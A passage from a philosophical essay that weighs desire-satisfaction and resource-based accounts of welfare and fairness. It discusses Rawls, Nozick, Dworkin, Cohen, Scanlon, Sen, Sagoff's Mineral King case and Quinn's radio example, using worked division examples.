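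Piper points out that these criticisms treat the parties as continuing persons, who will later live in the society they have chosen and may come to regret the choice. If the parties are only a device, none of them will later discover that she is a socialist. But this doesn't answer the objection, because actual socialists have to live under the principles. Suppose Ines wants to live in a village where the land belongs to everyone and nobody is richer than anyone else. Rawls's principles give her an income and the freedom to found such a village with others who want the same. They also make it easy for her neighbours to leave when they get a better offer. She wants the villagers to stand in a certain relation to each other, and an index of what each of them has doesn't include that relation.

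Rawls has a partial answer. The parties want income and wealth because people need them to pursue their aims and develop the moral powers, and a person needs only so much for that. As the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes, he said that even the difference principle doesn't require endless economic growth, and that a just society could stop accumulating capital altogether. The citizens of such a society are not the infinite consumers of Macpherson's essay. Rawls also rejects the charge of individualism, saying that people in a just society appreciate what others do as things they might have done themselves and take part in one another's lives through many associations.

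This shows that Ines's village is possible under Rawls's principles, but not that it would be as likely to last as a suburb of private houses. Nagel and Schwartz are right that primary goods aren't equally useful for every way of life, but it is less clear that this is unjust. A society that guaranteed the village's survival would have to stop people from leaving, or at least make leaving difficult. The parties have a strong reason to refuse this, because they might be among those who want to leave. The criticism also differs from the resource charge, because a list of goods can suit some people's aims better than others' without implying that those aims matter only as sources of satisfaction.

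### Goods without makers

The two rows of figures for the flatter and steeper societies don't show where the goods came from. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick objects that people behind a veil of ignorance will treat whatever they distribute as manna from heaven. But somebody made most of the things that people want to share out, and Nozick thinks that makers have claims to what they make. Because the parties know nothing about anyone's past, they can only choose principles that describe how holdings should end up, which rules out his own view that a distribution is just if people acquired their holdings in the right way.

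Rawls replies that the difference principle doesn't require any visible pattern of holdings. It is a principle for designing institutions, and once these are fair, people are entitled to what they earn by following the rules. If a violin maker in the flatter society becomes rich by selling instruments under those rules, the money she has left after tax is hers, and nobody has to take any of it back. Rawls also denies that anyone can work out what she would have had outside society, since she depends on its schools, markets and contract law.

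The reply shows that Rawls's principles allow for earning and making things. It doesn't refute Nozick, who believes that people have rights to property before any society decides on its rules. The original position has no place for such rights. Someone who accepts these rights will say that the parties lack relevant information, and Rawls can't use the parties' choice to refute that objection.

Pogge develops Nozick's point without assuming such rights. He calls the original position "recipient-oriented" because the parties consider how principles will affect the people they represent, not how those effects come about. He thinks this omission is important, because physical abuse by officials is morally worse than the same abuse by criminals whom the government has failed to deter, and unemployment that a law imposes is worse than unemployment that results from a badly designed economy. The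 reviewer isn't sure that the distinction always holds, since a government that deliberately stands by while some of its citizens murder others seems hardly better than one that does the killing itself. The reviewer also argues that the parties needn't see the rule of law and political participation merely as ways of producing good results, because these may matter in themselves to the people they represent.

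Pogge's criticism comes closest to the resource charge, because the parties do judge society by what people receive from it. But they know that the people they represent will want to do more than receive. One general fact they know is what Rawls calls the Aristotelian principle, that people usually enjoy an activity more when it uses more of their developed abilities, as chess does compared with draughts. The parties therefore have a reason to choose principles under which people can develop their talents. The powers and opportunities on the list of primary goods are also largely opportunities to do things. The people the parties represent are thus much closer to Macpherson's doer than to his consumer.

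But the parties still have to treat these opportunities as something that people get. Suppose two constitutions would lead to the same number of beatings, but under one of them the police would commit them all. Rawls's parties would reject that constitution because it would deprive people of a basic liberty, protection against arbitrary treatment by the state. That is the right decision, but their reason for it is incomplete. They count only the loss to the victims, while Pogge argues that it also matters that the victims' own government is beating them.

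## Whether fairness should compare satisfaction or resources

Rawls compares people's shares of primary goods and ignores how much satisfaction they get from them. A desire theorist may find this perverse. If satisfaction makes a life good, it seems natural to use satisfaction to judge whether a person has a fair share.

Suppose an official has 100 units of income to divide between Louis and Jude. Louis gets 1 unit of satisfaction from each unit of income. Jude has costly tastes and gets only a third as much. The table compares three ways of dividing the income.

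| Rule | Louis's income | Jude's income | Louis's satisfaction | Jude's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal satisfaction | 25 | 75 | 25 | 25 |
| Equal income | 50 | 50 | 50 | 16.7 |
| Greatest total satisfaction | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Because Jude is hard to satisfy, an official who wants equal satisfaction gives him three times as much as Louis, while a utilitarian gives him nothing, though the utilitarian might give Jude something if each extra unit satisfied Louis less than the one before. Equal satisfaction also makes Louis's income depend on Jude's tastes. If Jude refined his palate until each unit gave him only a ninth of a unit of satisfaction, Louis's income would fall from 25 to 10.

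Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, discusses another of Rawls's objections, which concerns offensive tastes. If a man enjoys discriminating against others, a society that equalises satisfaction would have to compensate him whenever it stopped him. Cohen accepts the objection but thinks an egalitarian can meet it by counting only inoffensive satisfaction. He also imagines an official from a Ministry of Equality asking people whether they are unusually happy today. In his view, such intrusion is a reason not to pursue equal satisfaction too far, but it doesn't show that people should have equal amounts of something else.

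Another problem with equalising satisfaction is that upbringing affects how easily people are satisfied. Prospect's *Sovereign Virtue*, a review of Dworkin's book of that name, cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that men generally learn to expect more from life than women do. Men therefore need more resources to reach a given level of satisfaction, and equalising satisfaction would reward them for their higher expectations.

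### The monument and the meal

The strength of a person's desire can also be a poor guide to what others owe him. In *Preference and urgency*, Scanlon (1975) imagines a man who would forgo a decent diet to build a monument to his god. By the usual test of what he would sacrifice, he wants the monument more than the food. If the strength of his desires determined the strength of his claims, his claim to help with the monument would be at least as strong as his claim to help with getting enough to eat. Scanlon denies this, because hunger is more urgent.

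A desire theorist about welfare can agree. She can say that the monument would do the man more good than a decent diet, but that this doesn't settle what strangers owe him. He may still spend his own money on the monument. The example counts against the separate claim that fairness requires comparing how far people get what they want.

It is harder to explain why food is more urgent. Scanlon calls a standard subjective if it rests only on the preferences of the people affected, and objective otherwise. He thinks people ordinarily judge urgency by an objective standard, but admits the reasons for doing so seem inconclusive and possibly circular. In a passage Rawls quotes in his essay in Sen and Williams's collection, Scanlon suggests that urgency may be "a construct put together for the purposes of moral argument". The construct is useful because people with different preferences can all accept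 it. The man's neighbours can accept that food is urgent because they all need to eat, even if they think his god doesn't exist. If this is the justification, people can agree that a hungry person has the stronger claim without believing that a meal is worth more than a monument.

### Responsibility for tastes

Rawls discusses a case much like Jude's in the same essay. One person is content with milk, bread and beans, while another is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. Rawls would give them equal incomes, although he knows this will not satisfy them equally. He argues that people help form their own tastes, and that those with modest tastes have presumably adjusted them over the years to the income they could expect. He thinks it would be unfair to give them less now to spare others the results of poor foresight or self-discipline. He adds that anyone who excuses the wine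 lover seems to regard citizens as "passive carriers of desires".

Rawls describes this as a division of responsibility. Society must secure people's liberties and opportunities and a fair share of other primary goods, and individuals must fit their aims to what they can expect. A strong desire is not by itself a reason for others to satisfy it. Rawls compares this to religious toleration, under which a citizen's hatred of another faith, however intense, gives him no claim to have that faith suppressed.

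Rawls expects Jude to adjust his tastes to his income, which fits awkwardly with Rawls's complaint about bare persons, who adjust their convictions to get more satisfaction. But his reason is different. He wants Jude to moderate his demands on other people, which Jude can do by going without wine while still loving it. Rawls does speak of revising aims, though, not just spending. If Hannah's faith required a pilgrimage she could never afford, this difference in reasons might not comfort her much.

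Brian Barry, in the book that Fleurbaey and colleagues edited, argues that people who value satisfaction needn't treat their wants as adjustable either. A football supporter wants her team to win, but it doesn't follow that she should switch to a team that wins more often. Barry holds only that it is better to satisfy the wants people actually have than not to, as long as nobody else's are satisfied less. That seems right, but it can't settle the division between Louis and Jude, because each unit given to one is a loss to the other.

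Cohen finds a different inconsistency in Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls argues against rewarding effort, because people's abilities and circumstances influence how hard they are willing to try, and nobody can separate this influence from what they deserve credit for. People also have only partial control over their tastes. Cohen asks why people who are partly responsible for their effort should get no reward for it, when people who are partly responsible for an expensive taste must bear the full penalty.

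### Dworkin's auction

Dworkin's defence of equal resources depends less on people's control over their tastes. He imagines castaways on an island who receive equal numbers of tokens and bid for everything there. Suppose Louis and Jude are the only castaways, and the island has 21 loaves of bread and 21 bottles of wine. Louis finds one loaf exactly as good as two bottles, while Jude finds one bottle exactly as good as two loaves. If each has 21 tokens and everything costs one token, Louis will buy all the bread and Jude all the wine.

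The result meets what Dworkin calls the envy test. Clayton (2002) explains in *Liberal Equality and Ethics* that a distribution passes the test when nobody prefers anyone else's bundle of resources to his own. The test doesn't concern feelings of envy. When there is only income to divide, an equal split is the only way to distribute all of it and pass. If Louis had 25 and Jude had 75, Louis would prefer Jude's share, and if Louis had 100 and Jude had nothing, Jude would prefer Louis's.

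Passing the test is necessary for equality but not sufficient. If an official exchanged everything on the island for fish and gave everyone the same amount, nobody would prefer another person's share, but a castaway who hated fish could still complain. An auction lets people's bids determine what they get. According to Pomona College's *Dworkin Notes for September 24*, it also makes the value of a share reflect what other people lose by not having it. If many castaways want wine, Jude has to pay more for a bottle. Clayton grants that if a vine disease made wine scarce, this would be bad luck for someone with Jude's tastes. But if Jude still wouldn't exchange bundles with anyone, he is no worse off than they are in the sense that matters to Dworkin.

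Dworkin's own example reverses the names, so Louis has taught himself to need old claret and plovers' eggs. Clayton reports the argument that someone like Louis can't in good faith call his tastes a handicap, because he complains of getting less satisfaction than others but would refuse cheaper tastes that would give him more. He cares about claret, not about satisfaction in general. The case for the object view relied on the same observation.

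Disabilities are different because people do regard them as handicaps. Dworkin would base compensation for them on the insurance people would have bought if they had all faced the same risks. He also treats some unwanted cravings as handicaps. But Cohen points out that people who love an expensive kind of music usually wish it were cheaper, not that they loved something else.

### Costly tastes as bad luck

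The philosopher Richard Arneson would equalise people's opportunities for welfare, a position between equal satisfaction and equal resources. On this view, a person who ends up less satisfied because of his own choices, such as a gambler who loses or someone who gives up satisfaction out of devotion to an ideal, has no claim on others. Louis doesn't have to pay for Jude's expensive wine if Jude trained himself to need it, but Jude has a claim to extra income if he couldn't help acquiring the taste and can't get rid of it.

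Cohen agrees that choice should make the difference, but he thinks Arneson's view is too narrow. He imagines a man who can't walk and needs an expensive wheelchair. The man is naturally cheerful and has plenty of opportunity for happiness, yet egalitarians would still want him to have the wheelchair. This counts against comparing only welfare. The man can also move his arms better than most people, but doing so causes him severe pain afterwards, which an expensive medicine would prevent. Cohen believes that egalitarians would want him to have the medicine too, and that they can't describe this as making up for a lack of resources, because his arms work well. The medicine is therefore a reason not to compare only resources.

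Cohen proposes equal access to advantage, which includes both satisfaction and resources. He admits that he can't say exactly what counts as advantage or how to compare its parts. His proposal differs from Arneson's in Dworkin's example of a man with very modest wants who reads Hemingway and cultivates a desire to watch bullfights. The man now needs more money than before to be as satisfied as other people, but still less than they need. According to Cohen, Arneson's principle would keep him poor because he didn't have to acquire the taste. Cohen sees nothing unjust in paying for a trip to Spain, since the man would still have fewer resources than others and no more welfare.

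Cohen and Dworkin disagree about whether people should be compensated for expensive tastes they didn't choose. Fred loves fishing, which is cheap, and Paul loves photography, which he can't afford. Paul has no complaint under Dworkin's envy test, because he could go fishing as easily as Fred. But Paul hates fishing and couldn't have helped hating it, so Cohen would subsidise his photography, much as towns subsidise leisure centres.

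But people don't choose most of their convictions either. Scanlon (1986), in *Equality of Resources and Equality of Welfare*, considers people raised in a religion that makes them feel guilty or places heavy demands on them. Equalising welfare would mean compensating them, which Scanlon finds distinctly odd. Relieving a religious burden might destroy its point, and believers accept such burdens because they think their religion is right, not because they were unlucky. An official who offered Hannah money to make up for her worries about sin would be treating her faith as an illness.

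Cohen partly allows for such cases by excluding disadvantages that appropriately reflect choices people *would* make, even if they never made them. Hannah would presumably choose her faith, but Paul might choose photography again too. The source of the burden separates the two cases better. Hannah's worries about sin are part of what she believes, but the price of camera equipment isn't part of what Paul loves about photography, so he can ask for help with the price without disowning the taste. This supports Cohen against Dworkin in Paul's case, though it doesn't settle how much Fred should pay.

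The boundary between tastes and resources is also uncertain. Scanlon is replying to the economist John Roemer, who offered a proof that any acceptable way of equalising resources also equalises welfare. In Roemer's example, Bob gets less out of corn than Andrea because of a difference in their endorphins, body chemicals that affect enjoyment. If endorphins count as a resource, Bob has less than Andrea even when they have equal amounts of corn. Similarly, if some chemical explains why Jude gets so little from his income, equalising resources could lead back to 25 for Louis and 75 for Jude.

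Scanlon answers that Roemer's assumptions already measure resources by the utility they produce. A defender of equal resources can instead list things such as food, shelter and education, and justify the list by the shared interests these things advance. The list has to be fair to people with different aims, but it needn't include everything that affects how satisfied they are.

### Using rankings without amounts

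In another chapter of the book Fleurbaey and colleagues edited, Fleurbaey and Maniquet show how a planner can respect people's preferences without knowing how much satisfaction anybody gets. The planner needs only each person's ranking of bundles of goods.

1. Take everything there is to divide, which on the island is 21 loaves and 21 bottles.
2. For each person, find the fraction of this total that he considers exactly as good as his own bundle.
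3. Look at the smaller fraction in each possible division, and prefer the division where it is larger.

Louis finds all the bread just as good as 14 loaves and 14 bottles of wine, since he would accept 14 bottles in place of 7 loaves. Jude finds all the wine just as good as that mixture. So if Louis gets the bread and Jude gets the wine, each has the equivalent of two-thirds of everything, and no other division gives both of them more.

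To equalise satisfaction instead, the planner needs to know how much satisfaction each person gets from each good. Suppose that Louis gets 2 units of satisfaction from a loaf and 1 from a bottle, while Jude gets one-third of a unit from a loaf and two-thirds from a bottle. The table compares the best division under each approach.

| | Louis's bundle | Jude's bundle | Louis finds his as good as | Jude finds his as good as |
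|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using rankings | 21 loaves | 21 bottles | 14 of each | 14 of each |
| Equal satisfaction (18 each) | 9 loaves | 12 loaves, 21 bottles | 6 of each | 18 of each |

If Jude became twice as hard to satisfy but ranked bundles as before, the top row would stay the same. With only income to divide, the method gives Louis and Jude 50 units each, because each considers the two shares equally good.

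On the island, the auction also produced this division. But an auction identifies only a best division, which may not be achievable, and Fleurbaey and Maniquet also want to compare imperfect policies. An even split of bread and wine gives each castaway the equivalent of 10.5 of each good. Another policy might give Louis all the bread and 6 bottles, which he finds as good as 16 of each, and leave Jude with 15 bottles, which he finds as good as 10 of each. The method favours the even split because 10.5 is more than Jude's 10.

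The fractions don't measure satisfaction, because Louis and Jude can each have the equivalent of two-thirds of the total while one is delighted and the other is miserable. Fleurbaey and Maniquet draw a convincing analogy with cutting a cake into equal pieces. Someone who does this doesn't compare how much people enjoy cake, even if a utilitarian with suitable assumptions would cut it the same way.

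The method depends on what the planner uses as the yardstick. If he used bread alone, Jude's 21 bottles would count as 42 loaves against Louis's 21, and Louis would receive 8.4 of the bottles. The planner must also give up Arrow's condition, because he needs to know how people rank their bundles against shares of the total, as well as how they rank two options.

Still, the method is a clear counterexample to the idea that anyone who respects preferences must treat satisfaction as a product. The planner uses Louis's and Jude's preferences to decide who gets the bread and who gets the wine, making sure that neither prefers the other's share to his own. He leaves them to decide what to want, and he doesn't try to produce satisfaction or distribute it equally.

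### Sen's objection

Fleurbaey and Maniquet assume in this chapter that people differ only in their preferences. But if Jude gets less from his income because he can't walk and spends 20 of his 50 units on transport, an equal split looks unfair. Rawls's index has the same weakness. Sen objected that Rawls considers goods rather than what goods do for people. Two people with the same income may differ greatly in their ability to get to work, stay healthy or take part in the life of their town. Sen calls such abilities capabilities and proposes comparing those.

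Cohen credits Sen with explaining why a contented disabled man who isn't especially poor can still have a claim to an expensive artificial limb. The man can't do something that other people can do, and this explains his claim when low satisfaction and low income can't. Rawls sets hard cases like this aside and assumes that everyone's capacities fall within a normal range. In a footnote to his essay in Sen and Williams's collection, he concedes that special medical needs will probably require a broader notion than primary goods, and that Sen's capabilities might provide it.

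Sen objects that Rawls pays too little attention to what means are for, which is nearly the reverse of objecting that Rawls reduces things to means. A wheelchair matters to a man who can't walk because of where he can go in it, and an index that includes only its price leaves that out.

### Calling something a resource

Theories like Dworkin's nevertheless describe the world as a stock of resources far more explicitly than preference-satisfaction theories do. In his auction, everything on the island is for sale, including its forests and rivers. Dworkin might therefore seem more vulnerable to the charge of reducing the world to resources than the desire theorists he criticises.

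But people often put a price on something for one purpose while also valuing it in other ways. When three sisters inherit their grandmother's violin and a house, they may have the violin appraised so that they can divide the inheritance fairly, with whoever keeps the violin taking a smaller share of the house. The sister who keeps it can still love it because her grandmother played it. Similarly, Scanlon lists protection against religious discrimination among the resources that people need, and Hannah can claim that protection without thinking of God as a resource. Rawls makes the related point that standards of comparison depend on their purpose. People choose a friend's birthday present by what the friend would like, while doctors choose a treatment by what the patient needs.

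So calling something a resource for the purpose of fair division doesn't commit anyone to valuing it only as a resource. An official who compares people's satisfaction can make the same defence. He may give Jude 75 units because he thinks people should be equally satisfied, and also believe that good wine, forests and knowledge are valuable in themselves. His rule is unfair to Louis for the reasons Rawls and Dworkin give, but it doesn't imply that only satisfaction is valuable in itself.

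The charge has more force if fair division is the only ground on which a society may act. Cohen notes that if relieving misery always came first, there would be no money to maintain cathedrals. He doesn't think this shows that people should have equal amounts of something other than welfare, because equality can be one value among several. Dworkin's theory is stricter. Clayton explains that a government that subsidised humanist societies because it considered their way of life better than a religious one would make people's shares unequal. A government that follows the theory therefore can't protect a forest merely because it believes the forest is valuable in itself. If the castaways who love the forest can't outbid those who want timber, they will lose it. Anyone who thinks this would be wrong, whatever the bids, has to object before the auction begins, when the castaways are deciding what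 to put up for sale.

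## Valuing and pursuing things for their own sake

A castaway may oppose selling the forest even if she has no objection to the price, because she thinks bidding is the wrong way to decide what happens to it. Premise 4 of the resource charge is a general form of her complaint: pursuing worthwhile things, finding meaning in life and respecting oneself all require a relation to the world that a consumer doesn't have to his goods. To assess the part about pursuit, we first need to know what it is to treat something as a resource.

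### Use and other ways of valuing

In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), Elizabeth Anderson argues that use differs from respect, appreciation and love in kind, not just in strength. To use a thing, in her sense, is to subordinate it to one's own ends. Someone who only uses his bicycle will happily swap it for another that is as fast and comfortable. Each way of valuing has its own standards for what a person should feel, notice and do. Someone who loves a friend will be anxious when she falls ill. Someone who admires a chess player from a distance has less cause for anxiety if the player falls ill, but ought to be able to follow her games.

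A person treats something as a resource when he values it only for its use, so someone who wants a thing for its own sake isn't treating it as a resource. Ruth, for example, wants her old walnut tree to live and wouldn't exchange it for a healthier one. A desire theorist can say that the tree's survival is good for Ruth without implying that she should treat the tree as a resource.

Anderson's view does support a subtler complaint, which is that even the object view locates the good in the survival of Ruth's tree and not in the tree itself. Desire theorists usually understand wanting as wanting some state of affairs to obtain. But people love and respect other people, animals and things, and Anderson holds that states of affairs mostly matter to us because these matter to us. Ruth wants the tree to live because she cares about the tree. A widower who still loves his wife may have nothing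 left to want for her, and when he takes flowers to her grave he is expressing his love, not trying to bring anything about.

This seems right about how people value things, but it is less damaging to a theory of welfare than it looks. A desire theorist has to explain when Ruth's life goes better. The theorist can say that it goes better when the tree survives because Ruth wants it to survive, and that she wants this because she loves the tree. This would be a problem only if the theorist also claimed that love is nothing more than a collection of wants, which the theory doesn't require.

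Anderson also applies her distinctions to markets. According to Pomona College's *Anderson's criticism of markets*, she argues that letting people buy and sell certain things can make it impossible to value those things in other ways. She takes freedom to include having significant options for expressing different kinds of valuing, so she concludes that limiting what people may sell can make them freer. Debra Satz doubts that markets generally have this effect on how people value things. In Boston Review's *The Egalitarian Intuition*, she accepts that selling a friendship destroys it, but points out that a religious person can buy a bible without thinking the price expresses its worth. Satz is right about bibles, and her point is also a reason for caution about the resource charge, because if a price doesn't determine how the buyer values a thing, the strength of a desire needn't determine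 it either.

### Mineral King

In the 1960s the United States Forest Service chose Walt Disney's company to develop a ski resort in Mineral King, a remote valley almost surrounded by Sequoia National Park in California. The plan included motels, restaurants and swimming pools for 14,000 visitors a day, and a new twenty-mile highway. The philosopher Mark Sagoff used to discuss the case with his students, and he describes their reactions in *The Allocation and Distribution of Resources* (2007), a chapter of *The Economy of the Earth*, which first appeared in 1988. He asked who had visited the valley or would visit it if it stayed wild. About six students raised their hands. The others mentioned the mosquitoes and the lack of films. Nearly all of them, however, would have liked to visit the resort. Sagoff then asked whether the government was right to let Disney build it, and nearly all of them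 said it was wrong.

In *At the Shrine of Our Lady of Fatima* (1981), Sagoff argues that people act as consumers to get what they want for themselves, and as citizens to get what they think is right for the community. He gives examples from his own life. He admits that he once had some traffic tickets fixed and later helped vote the corrupt judge out of office. He also buys drinks in disposable bottles while urging his state senator to ban the bottles.

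An economist might treat the students' opposition as one more preference and try to put a price on it. Suppose that 28 students would each pay $50 a year to use the resort and that six would pay $50 to visit the wild valley. Leaving aside the cost of construction, the resort's total is $1,400 and the valley's is $300. If the 28 would also pay an average of $45 to stop the resort on principle, that adds $1,260 to the valley's total, which rises to $1,560 and exceeds the resort's. But if the students had less money and could offer only $35 on average, the valley's total would be $1,280 and the resort's would again be higher, even though neither the valley nor anyone's reasons for protecting it had changed.

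Sagoff thinks it is a mistake to price the students' opposition at all. They have made a claim that could be true or false, and the right response is to ask for their reasons. He notes that the economist defends his own belief that policies ought to be efficient with arguments, instead of asking how much his colleagues would pay to see it prevail. Sagoff prefers a view he takes from Kant, that a person is "a judge of values, not a mere haver of wants".

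Sagoff's argument needs some repair. Russell Keat's *Citizens, Consumers and the Environment* (1994) provides part of it by distinguishing two things people might mean when they call a clean river valuable. They might mean that it contributes to their own lives, perhaps because they enjoy looking at it, or that polluting it would be wrong whatever it did for them. Keat agrees with Sagoff that treating the second claim as a preference misrepresents it, just as it would be absurd to decide a criminal trial by measuring how strongly the jurors want a conviction. But someone who makes the first claim and refuses to put a price on her enjoyment of the river may still be talking about her own good. She may only be denying that money can measure it, as most people would if someone offered to buy one of their friendships.

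Keat also criticises Sagoff's account of reasons. Sagoff follows the philosopher Richard Rorty in describing rational debate in terms of virtues such as tolerance and a willingness to listen. But people can listen politely and still give irrelevant reasons. For the students' opposition to be more than a politely expressed want, some considerations must bear on the question. Keat compares this to choosing between scientific theories, where accuracy and simplicity are both relevant but no formula determines how to weigh them. At Mineral King, the relevant considerations might include how few such valleys are left and how much pleasure the resort would give to people who can't hike.

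The students want the valley left alone because they think the resort would be wrong, so their opposition is both a preference, in the broad sense, and a judgement. That opposition differs from their wish to ski in how it would change. A student who broke her leg might lose interest in skiing without learning that skiing was worse than she thought. But her opposition to the resort should change only if she finds a reason to change it. If someone convinced her that the valley was nothing special, she would drop her objection and wouldn't feel that she had missed out on anything.

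The courts had trouble with the same distinction. The National Park Service's *Challenge of the Big Trees* describes how the Sierra Club, a conservation group, sued to stop the project. In 1972 the Supreme Court rejected the suit because the club hadn't shown that the project was directly harming it, though the Court made clear that the club could modify the suit and try again. Its members would have had a better case if they had argued that the resort would spoil their hiking than if they had argued that it was wrong.

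The students' opposition poses a dilemma for someone who believes that only welfare matters. If she counts it as a desire, a moral view gains weight when its supporters feel strongly, even if their reasons are terrible. If she leaves it out, she ignores what they said was most important. A desire theorist who isn't a welfarist can limit her theory to what would be good for each student and leave them to argue about what should happen to the valley. She may still have to say that a student who never goes near Mineral King is better off if it stays wild, which is the same difficulty as in Parfit's example of the stranger.

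Sagoff came to reject more than the pricing of moral views. Resources' *Environmental Economics* reports that he doubts whether satisfying preferences contributes meaningfully to social welfare at all. In a passage in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Price, Principle, and the Environment*, he complains that environmentalists who defend nature by listing its benefits have borrowed the vocabulary of commerce. Yet his division between consumers and citizens concedes a good deal to the economists, because it suggests that people merely have wants when they shop, ski or choose a career. Keat thinks this is a mistake, since the pursuit of consumption also rests on values that people share and can debate. If he is right, the students could also give reasons for wanting to ski.

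### Wanting as a response to value

Several philosophers have argued that people nearly always want a thing because they see something good in it, and would stop pursuing it if they came to think there was nothing good there. On this view, wanting is a response to value, or at least to apparent value, so a theory on which wanting a thing *makes* it good gets the explanation backwards.

Warren Quinn's essay "Putting Rationality in Its Place" (1993) contains the best-known example. Quinn imagines being in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio that he sees is off. He doesn't do it to hear music, the news or anything else. Quinn thinks this state gives him no reason to turn on a radio, not even a weak one. If a desire is only a disposition to act, it can explain what a person does without making sense of it. Quinn thinks most behaviour makes sense because the person sees something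 good in what he is doing.

Quinn was writing about reasons, but his example is at least as awkward for a preference-satisfaction theory of welfare. If any disposition to act counts as a desire, the theory implies that this man's life gets better with each silent radio he switches on, which is hard to believe.

Joseph Raz makes a related claim about goals in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). People adopt goals for reasons, and they don't want to achieve a goal if those reasons turn out to be mistaken. Suppose Tess reads aloud to an elderly neighbour every Thursday because she thinks he enjoys it. But he has gone deaf and is too polite to tell her. If Tess found out, she wouldn't consider her Thursdays a success just because she had wanted to read to him and had done so. She would give up the goal and wouldn't count giving it up as a frustration.

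On a theory that counts only informed desires, reading to her neighbour also does Tess no good, because she wouldn't want to do it if she knew that he was deaf. Raz would instead say that she wouldn't want to do it because there would be no point in it, which is closer to how Tess would think about it herself. The two accounts also imply different verdicts about a person who knows all the facts and still wants something worthless, and this case matters most for the meaning of a life.

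But Raz still thinks a person's good depends partly on her will. There are far more worthwhile things to do than anyone has time for, and often there is no reason to think one better than the rest. A woman who could become a good cellist or a good botanist doesn't have to work out which is more valuable. Once she has taken up the cello and come to care about it, her success as a cellist is part of how well her life is going, which it wouldn't have been if she had chosen botany. Raz can therefore also agree with desire theorists about the hermit. Friendship is valuable, but that doesn't mean a man who has devoted himself to solitary prayer is failing at something.

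The claim that wanting responds to value is more convincing for things like friendships and careers than for flavours. Someone who prefers coffee to tea needn't see anything in coffee that tea drinkers have overlooked. She likes the taste, and her liking it seems to make it worth having. Sagoff concedes this when he lets the market decide how many yo-yos a country should make, or whether pens should have black or blue ink. The critic therefore can't say that wanting never creates value, but he can still object that a theory modelled on choosing between coffee and tea will misdescribe a woman who chooses the cello.

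### Judging one's own desires

People also judge their desires. In "What Is Human Agency?" (1977), Charles Taylor distinguishes weak from strong evaluation. In weak evaluation, a person chooses between things she wants because she can't have them all. If she is hungry and also wants to swim, she has to decide which to do first, though she wouldn't have to if the pool had a café. In strong evaluation, she judges a desire itself to be worthy or unworthy. Suppose she thinks of a cutting remark about a colleague who has just won a prize. She keeps quiet because the remark would be spiteful, not because making it would keep her from something else she wants.

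A desire theorist might say that the woman with the cutting remark also has a stronger desire not to act on spite. Taylor answers that desires about desires can be weak evaluations too. A guest may want to lose his appetite before a dinner because he knows the food will be bad, though he sees nothing wrong with being hungry. The woman, by contrast, rejects her desire because she has some idea of the kind of person she should be, and she could be wrong about that. She might come to see that what she had been calling spite was honest criticism.

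Describing both cases as a contest between stronger and weaker desires leaves out this difference. Taylor thinks utilitarians are drawn to leaving it out because they hope to turn every conflict into a calculation. In his essay in the collection edited by Sen and Williams, he argues that people live by distinctions between higher and lower goods that don't reduce to amounts of one thing, and that ignoring these distinctions because they are hard to measure doesn't make us more rational.

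It isn't clear, though, how much a theory of welfare has to capture. If the woman would hate to be a spiteful person, the desire theorist can say that she is better off for having kept quiet, whatever her reasons. Taylor can reply that this gets the right answer by luck. If the woman's contempt for spite faded while her enjoyment of it grew, the theorist would have to say that spite had become good for her, though she would call the change a corruption if she considered it beforehand. The case is like Ann's pill, but it concerns a moral character instead of a river. Many people will find it easier here to accept that the changed woman is doing well and to condemn her on other grounds, since they already suspect that some spiteful people enjoy their lives.

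### Activities whose point emerges in doing them

In *The Retrieval of Ethics* (2009), Talbot Brewer criticizes the common philosophical view that to act is to try to bring about some state of affairs that one wants. He thinks this view fits a man who wants a dry basement, but not what he calls dialectical activities, such as music-making, conversation and friendship. People start these with only a dim sense of what is good about them and come to understand it better by taking part.

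A retired man takes up the cello, at first wanting to play a certain slow movement in tune. After a year he can, and he finds that it wasn't quite what he was after. He begins to hear how the music is phrased and to want his playing to follow that phrasing. Later he may think that this, too, was only part of it. If someone had asked him at the start what state of affairs he wanted, he would have described something that now seems to him hardly worth having. But he regards his later desires as a better grasp of what first drew him to the cello, so it would be odd to say that he has simply swapped one desire for another.

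Friendship is even harder to describe as bringing about a state of affairs. Two people become friends by spending time together and taking an interest in each other. Someone who set out to make it true that he had a friend, and considered his aim achieved once it was true, would have misunderstood what he wanted.

Defenders of the desire theory can accommodate much of this. The object of a desire can be vague, and it can be an ongoing activity. The cellist may have wanted all along to play well, whatever that turns out to involve, just as a reader can want to know how a novel ends without knowing the ending. He may also want, at every stage, to be doing what he is then doing. On either description, he gets what he wants by playing and does not have to wait for a finished product.

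Brewer can answer that "whatever playing well turns out to involve" refers to a standard that the man's desires don't set. The man is trying to find out what good playing is, and he can get it wrong. That seems true, so the desire theorist can't claim that all the standards in a person's life come from that person's desires. But she doesn't need that claim. She can let musicians say what good playing is and still hold that playing well benefits this man, and not his bored neighbour, because he is the one who cares about it.

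### Attraction, and seeing something as good

Quinn's radio man is a problem for anyone who identifies desires with dispositions to act, but Chris Heathwood doesn't identify them. He can give the same reply he gives to Parfit's addictive drug example and count only desires for what truly appeals to a person. Nothing about a switched-on radio appeals to Quinn's man, so he doesn't want the radios on in the sense that matters for welfare.

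To test this reply, suppose that he does find turning on radios appealing. He loves the click of the switch and the glow of the dial, and he feels wistful when a radio is silent. His hobby is now eccentric, but we can understand why he goes down the corridor, and most people would allow that he gets something out of it. The example therefore supports Heathwood, because adding attraction is enough to make the benefit believable even though the radios are no more worthwhile than before.

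Quinn's supporters will say that the added attraction matters only because it brings pleasure, and that pleasure is a good the man recognises. Heathwood, however, holds that a sensation is a pleasure because the person having it wants it for its own sake at the time. If he is right, the appeal to pleasure is also an appeal to desire. His account is plausible for tastes and tickles, but it is less obvious that a cellist's pleasure in a phrase consists in wanting a sensation, since the cellist is attending to the music.

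Another way to include what Quinn thought was missing is to hold, as some philosophers do, that seeing a thing as good is part of wanting it. On this view, when Ann wants the river clean, a clean river strikes her as good, even if she hasn't judged that it is. A person can be strongly drawn to a fourth drink that she firmly believes is a bad idea, and the drink still looks good to her in some way, just as a stick in water looks bent to someone who knows it is straight.

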